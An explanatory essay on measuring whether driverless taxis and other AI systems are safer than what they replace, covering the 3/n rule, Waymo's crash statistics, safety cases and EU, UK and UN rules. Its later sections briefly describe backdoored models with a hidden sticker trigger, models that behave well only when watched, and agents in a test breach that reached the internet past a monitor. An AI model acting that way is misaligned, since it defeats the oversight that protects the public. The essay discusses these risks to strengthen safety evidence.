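An operator can fit a self-driving taxi with guards, speed limits and a backup controller and still not know whether it is safer than the drivers it replaces. The obvious way to find out is to drive it and count the accidents. The rarer the accident, the more driving this takes.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on average once in 100 trials has a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without failing, so 100 clean trials prove little. Its chance of getting through 300 is 4.9%.

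To turn a clean run into a limit on the failure rate, engineers usually look for the value of p at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Any system with a higher rate would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what people knew about the system before the test. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

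*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to driverless cars, counting each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

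Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. If a fleet has x deaths, chance makes that number vary by roughly √x, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. For a margin of 20%, x has to be (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

By RAND's method, a fleet would have to drive 5 billion miles to prove that it has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes this method, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This hardly affects the 5 billion figure, since the fleet would have about 44 deaths over that distance. But for a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, the same formula gives only 78 million miles. This is too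 few, because even driving that far without a death would not show that the fleet is as safe as human drivers.

No practical test could show that an aircraft meets aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The test would require 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day about 820 years. Aircraft engineers instead rely on calculations for random hardware faults, and on simple designs and careful checking for systematic faults.

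Thorough checking can make the makers of a controller almost certain that it has no dangerous design fault, as it can with a simple guard. Testing can reduce the remaining doubt, but only about faults that show up often. A 10,000-hour test would almost certainly reveal a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 hours, but would have a 99.9% chance of missing one that causes a failure once in ten million hours. Checking can't give the makers of a trained vision model the same assurance, because they usually know that it has some dangerous flaws.

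### Waymo's record

Waymo has published more evidence than any other driverless service. Waymo says that by the end of June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is about the distance RAND calculated, but the taxis had crashes during those miles.

Waymo compares these crashes with those that human drivers of passenger vehicles would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both counts exclude freeways, and Waymo includes every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

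| Type of crash | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The ranges in the last column account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human benchmark. The first row is based on three Waymo crashes. Waymo counts a serious injury only when a police report confirms it, and lists the crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three serious-injury crashes were missed this way, the reduction would fall from 95% to about 90%.

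The newest peer-reviewed study, by Waymo's own researchers, covers the first 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports.

#### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, instead tried to count only crashes that people would normally report. Until June 2025, driverless-car companies had to report even a scratch to the federal government, whereas human drivers often don't report a dent. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They answered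 "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes. Waymo's driverless taxis, which covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, were involved in 64 of them.

Waymo's taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries (68% to 89%). The taxis ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of the taxis 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that figure just includes no difference.

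Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that the sample is small, since human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the same period. Waymo has a good answer to this kind of objection, which is that the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group, and 64 crashes are enough to tell 1.28 from 4.06. They are too few to settle some details, such as the rate of crashes with cyclists. Waymo had only three of these, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, with an interval from 62% below to 269% above. The later figures in the table are much better evidence about cyclists, with nine crashes where Waymo would expect 65 from human drivers.

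#### Insurance claims

Insurance claims partly reflect fault, because people claim against a company when they think it is liable. They also don't depend on anyone's judgement about what belongs in a police report. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* reports nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, which are 88% and 92% fewer than the human baseline.

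The study also compared Waymo with a stricter benchmark, human drivers in the newest cars, which often brake automatically in an emergency. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers. The injury figure is based on only two Waymo claims, so the true reduction could plausibly be anything from about 64% to 99%. Waymo lists the study as still under peer review. An earlier, peer-reviewed study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims.

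### Which human drivers?

Estimates of the human crash rate can differ more between studies than estimates of Waymo's rate. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo weights its estimate towards the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most and adds the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including suburbs, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. They also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes, so the final results differ less than the human benchmarks do. By Waymo's method, its taxis had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 76% fewer by the IIHS method.

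Weighting by neighbourhood seems right, because a taxi in a dense city centre faces more hazards than a commuter in the suburbs. The allowance for unreported crashes is less certain, since it is a national average and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

A comparison can also mislead if it mixes units. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's figures count vehicles, so they should be compared with the 3.3. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles, and comparing that with Waymo's 1.28 crashed vehicles per million miles would greatly understate the difference.

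Waymo's advantage would shrink but not disappear if we accepted some critics' complaint that beating the average driver is too easy. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the human bar far too low, and Teoh and colleagues also say that crashing less than people do doesn't make a service "safe". The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, according to figures that Kalra and Paddock cite. If we cut the human rate of injury crashes by the same 41%, which is probably too much, Waymo's rate would still be about 70% lower.

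A benchmark based on average drivers also changes over time. The American traffic death rate rose from 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, RAND's calculation requires only 224 million miles without a death, so a new system becomes easier to approve when people drive worse.

### Objections to the record

#### Empty cars

Driverless taxis often crash with nobody inside, which lowers the chance that someone is hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo taxis were empty when they crashed. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the size of this effect by comparing crashes of similar severity. Someone was hurt in 65.6% of the human drivers' crashes but in only 28.1% of the driverless cars' crashes. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the injury rate rose to 43.8%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference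 between human drivers and driverless cars.

Empty cars probably explain part of the fall in injury crashes, but Waymo argues convincingly that they don't explain all of it. Waymo says it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the seat. Crashes in which airbags opened fell by 82%, the same as crashes with injuries.

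Teoh and colleagues consider it a real benefit that fewer people are at risk, but say extra traffic could reduce or reverse it. Waymo miscalculates when it says that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. On Waymo's figures, its taxis have 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. Each mile that replaces human driving therefore avoids 82% of a human driver's risk for that mile, and each mile that nobody would otherwise have driven adds 18% of that risk. The service increases total crashes if it adds more than about 4.6 new miles for every mile it replaces, however small the growth in total traffic. That ratio seems unlikely for a taxi service, but it depends on whether passengers would otherwise have driven, walked or taken the bus.

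#### Slow roads and familiar places

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Analysts warn that the taxis drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's benchmark comes from the same areas, so the comparison is reasonably fair there. It provides little evidence that the taxis are safer than human drivers in snow or on freeways, where the taxis had trouble with construction zones.

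The results also cover only one company, Waymo. Its competitors publish few mileage figures or none, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars, but whether that is a good or bad record depends on how far the cars drove.

Jang works around this by comparing types of crash instead of crashes per mile, so the comparison can include every company. In rear-end collisions above a minimum severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two were equally common. The ratio was similar without the dominant company, but there were so few cases that the uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 0.45. This comparison can't show whether any of these cars crash less often than human drivers do.

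Jang also found that using towing as a sign of severity would overstate how bad the crashes in the federal data were. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other party's vehicle in 159. This difference doesn't show that the automated cars were more badly damaged, because companies also tow a lightly damaged car when it can no longer drive itself.

#### Remote help

Waymo's staff advise its taxis remotely in difficult situations, so some people doubt that the AI deserves credit for the safety record. Waymo answers that remote help has always been part of the design and that an outside auditor found its programme in line with industry practice. This answer is sufficient for a comparison with the old system, because passengers and pedestrians need to know whether the whole service, including its remote staff, is safer.

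But the record then applies only to a service with enough staff on duty. During the San Francisco power cut there were not enough, and the taxis delayed an ambulance and blocked fire engines. Waymo says, correctly, that its figures include collisions with taxis that stop unexpectedly, but a count of crashes leaves out harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed behind one.

#### Deaths

Fatal crashes are the most important outcome and the one with the least evidence. The IIHS study found none in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have been in about 1.1 over the distance Waymo drove. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

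People have since died in crashes that involved Waymo's taxis. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The taxi did nothing wrong, but the crash still counts because the benchmark also includes human drivers who are hit while waiting at a light. A fleet with two fatal crashes would have to drive about 286 million miles to show that it does no worse than a benchmark of 2.2. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to judge deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

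As indirect evidence, the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The company ran these simulations itself, and because they covered only past crashes, they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

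Software updates make the problem worse. Waymo's fleet was driving about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. If a new version goes out every month, a month without a death limits that version's fatal crash rate to 3 ÷ 17 million, or 18 per 100 million miles, which is eight times the human rate. Waymo combines the data from all its versions, as researchers usually do when they study car safety equipment, but this assumes that the latest version is at least as good as the earlier ones. The assumption is easy to check for injuries, because human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over 17 million miles, so it would soon be clear if a version were no safer than human drivers.

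### Why a good record is weak evidence against attackers

A crash record includes both incompetence and hardware failure on the roads where the cars drive. A crash counts whether the software misjudged a gap or a part broke. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure, in which a wheel came off. The record would also include a crash caused by a flipped bit, even if nobody found the cause.

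The 3/n rule doesn't work for intrusions, because it assumes that each mile is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, whereas a group of attackers can prepare for years and then hijack the whole fleet in one evening. If nobody had taken over a taxi in 271 million miles, the rule would put the takeover rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, even if attackers were preparing such a hijacking. Kalra and Paddock list cyberattacks as a serious new risk of driverless cars, but their calculation can't measure that risk.

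Detecting indoctrination poses the same problem. If someone has taught the fleet to roll through stop signs that have a small yellow sticker, the taxis will have an excellent record until the stickers go up. Driving another 100 million miles on streets without stickers would not reveal the rule.

Waymo's figures imply that it has avoided 841 injury crashes so far. A single attack that caused as many would cancel that benefit. The crash record doesn't show how likely such an attack is, so an operator has to use other evidence, such as how much it cost hired hackers to break in or how many planted clips it took to change a test model. Unlike a crash record, which gets stronger with every mile, this evidence goes out of date as attackers improve.

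### Safety cases

No single kind of evidence covers all four failures, so operators have to combine several. They can do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. A safety case begins with a main claim, such as "this taxi service is safe enough for Phoenix", and supports it with narrower claims, evidence for each, and the reasons they add up to the main claim.

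For the taxi, the claim about incompetence might rest on crash records and simulations, the claim about hardware on measured failure rates, the claim about intrusion on attempted break-ins, and the claim about indoctrination on checks of the training data. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release its software. It divides the possible hazards into groups, sets a limit for each and collects evidence that the system meets the limits. Waymo later checks the argument against the crash record, but says the record alone doesn't establish that the service is "safe enough".

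#### How much confidence a safety case deserves

If the main claim needs every narrower claim to be true, the doubts about each one add up. Suppose reviewers think there is a 2% chance that the claim about incompetence is wrong, 0.1% for hardware, 10% for intrusion and 10% for indoctrination. The chance that at least one is wrong could then be as high as 22.1%. Another year of hardware tests could reduce that by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the operator should spend the year on the other claims.

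Such percentages are usually guesses. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen proposed ways of calculating confidence in a safety case and found that all of them could give implausible results. Many reviewers therefore look for specific reasons why a claim might be false, which they call defeaters. A defeater for the claim "the two cameras fail independently" might be that both face the evening sun. The operator has to refute it, change the design or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed the layered guards for cars, also recommend this approach. They treat a claim as justified only when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision.

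Reviewers need to be independent and to want to find mistakes. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed its safety case the year before. An official inquiry found that they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had left many hazards open or wrongly classified. The fuel and hot-air pipes that probably caused the fire had been next to each other throughout those decades.

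### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases for the most advanced general-purpose models are still at an early stage. Feakins and colleagues call the debate about them "nascent" and want to rethink their foundations by drawing on industries with longer experience. The developer of a general-purpose model lacks the fixed design and list of known hazards that a nuclear engineer can start from, because people will use the model for purposes nobody has thought of and its abilities become clear only after training.

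The simplest argument is that a model isn't capable of causing a disaster. In 2024, researchers at AISI and elsewhere published a template for making this argument about hacking, in which a developer divides an attack into tasks and shows that the model can't do them. The argument can work well for a weak model but fails for one that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, as Claude Mythos Preview did.

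A developer then has to argue either that its safeguards would stop the model from doing harm, or that the model can be trusted not to try. The first argument is easier to test, since a separate team can instruct a model to get past the safeguards and count how often it succeeds. A low count is weak evidence about attacks the team didn't think of. The second argument is harder to test, because a model that detects tests may behave well only while people are watching.

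In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before they continue training frontier models. Under most earlier proposals, developers would make one before release. The earlier deadline makes sense after the Hugging Face breach, in which agents did the harm during a test and most of them ran on a model that had not yet been released. It is also harder to meet, because the model keeps changing during training, so a developer has to set limits in advance and stop if the model crosses them.

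The breach also shows that reviewers would need evidence of how staff respond to an alarm. Before July, OpenAI could have claimed that monitors would detect an agent that reached the internet and that staff would then stop it. In June a monitor did raise the alarm, but the staff let the run continue. An unannounced drill, in which reviewers triggered the alarm and timed the response, would have been more useful than a convincing description of the monitor. Whether the proposal improves safety will depend on who can run such drills and refuse permission to continue.

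### What laws and standards demand

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It covers all four failures to some extent. Makers must state how accurate the system is and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups. They must also protect it against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, including by poisoning its training data or giving it inputs designed to cause mistakes.

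Article 15 gives no figures and doesn't require a comparison with what the AI replaces. A model that sets drug doses could comply and still make more mistakes than the pharmacists it replaced, although other parts of the Act and medical device law might prevent this. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the article's requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as controlling a power grid, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but the EU has to take its requirements into account when it writes new approval rules for cars.

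Rules for driverless cars more often use a human baseline. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer than they would be without the cars. The first aim is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, because a careful and competent driver isn't drunk or reading messages. The second concerns overall road safety, so adding a great deal of traffic would count against even a safe service.

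Nobody records how many miles careful drivers travel, so regulators can't calculate their crash rate. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, uses a model of a driver instead. A car must avoid the collisions that a competent and careful driver could have avoided. In guidance for situations such as another car cutting in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes hard. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels 19 metres before the brakes begin to act. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft regulation that extends the competent and careful driver standard to automated driving in general and requires a safety case.

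Testers can use this method to assess a car before it is driven on public roads, but only in the situations they think of. The method also sets no acceptable level of risk from intrusion, because it compares the car with a human driver, who can't be taken over by radio. UN Regulation 155 separately requires carmakers to have a system for managing cyber risks, but it doesn't specify how the resulting cars should compare with older ones.

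International standards for cars divide the work in a similar way. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation, which is close to incompetence as defined here. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI, including how makers should choose and check training data. It also calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI is safe enough.

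| Rule or standard | What it requires | Pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | None |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Britain) | Principles that aim for the safety of careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Yes, for both aims |
| UN Regulation 157 | Avoiding collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid | Yes, a model driver |
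| UN Regulation 155 | A system for managing cyber risks | None |
| French GAME rule | Safety at least equal to comparable existing systems | Yes, though usually a system of the same type |
| ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Controlled development and evidence of safety | None |
| ISO 21448 | Limits on the risk from situations the system can't handle | Optional; the maker may choose one |

The rules with a human baseline mainly cover how well the car drives. No rule in the table sets a pre-AI baseline specifically for intrusion or indoctrination, although an attack that injured enough people would break the British promise of safer roads.
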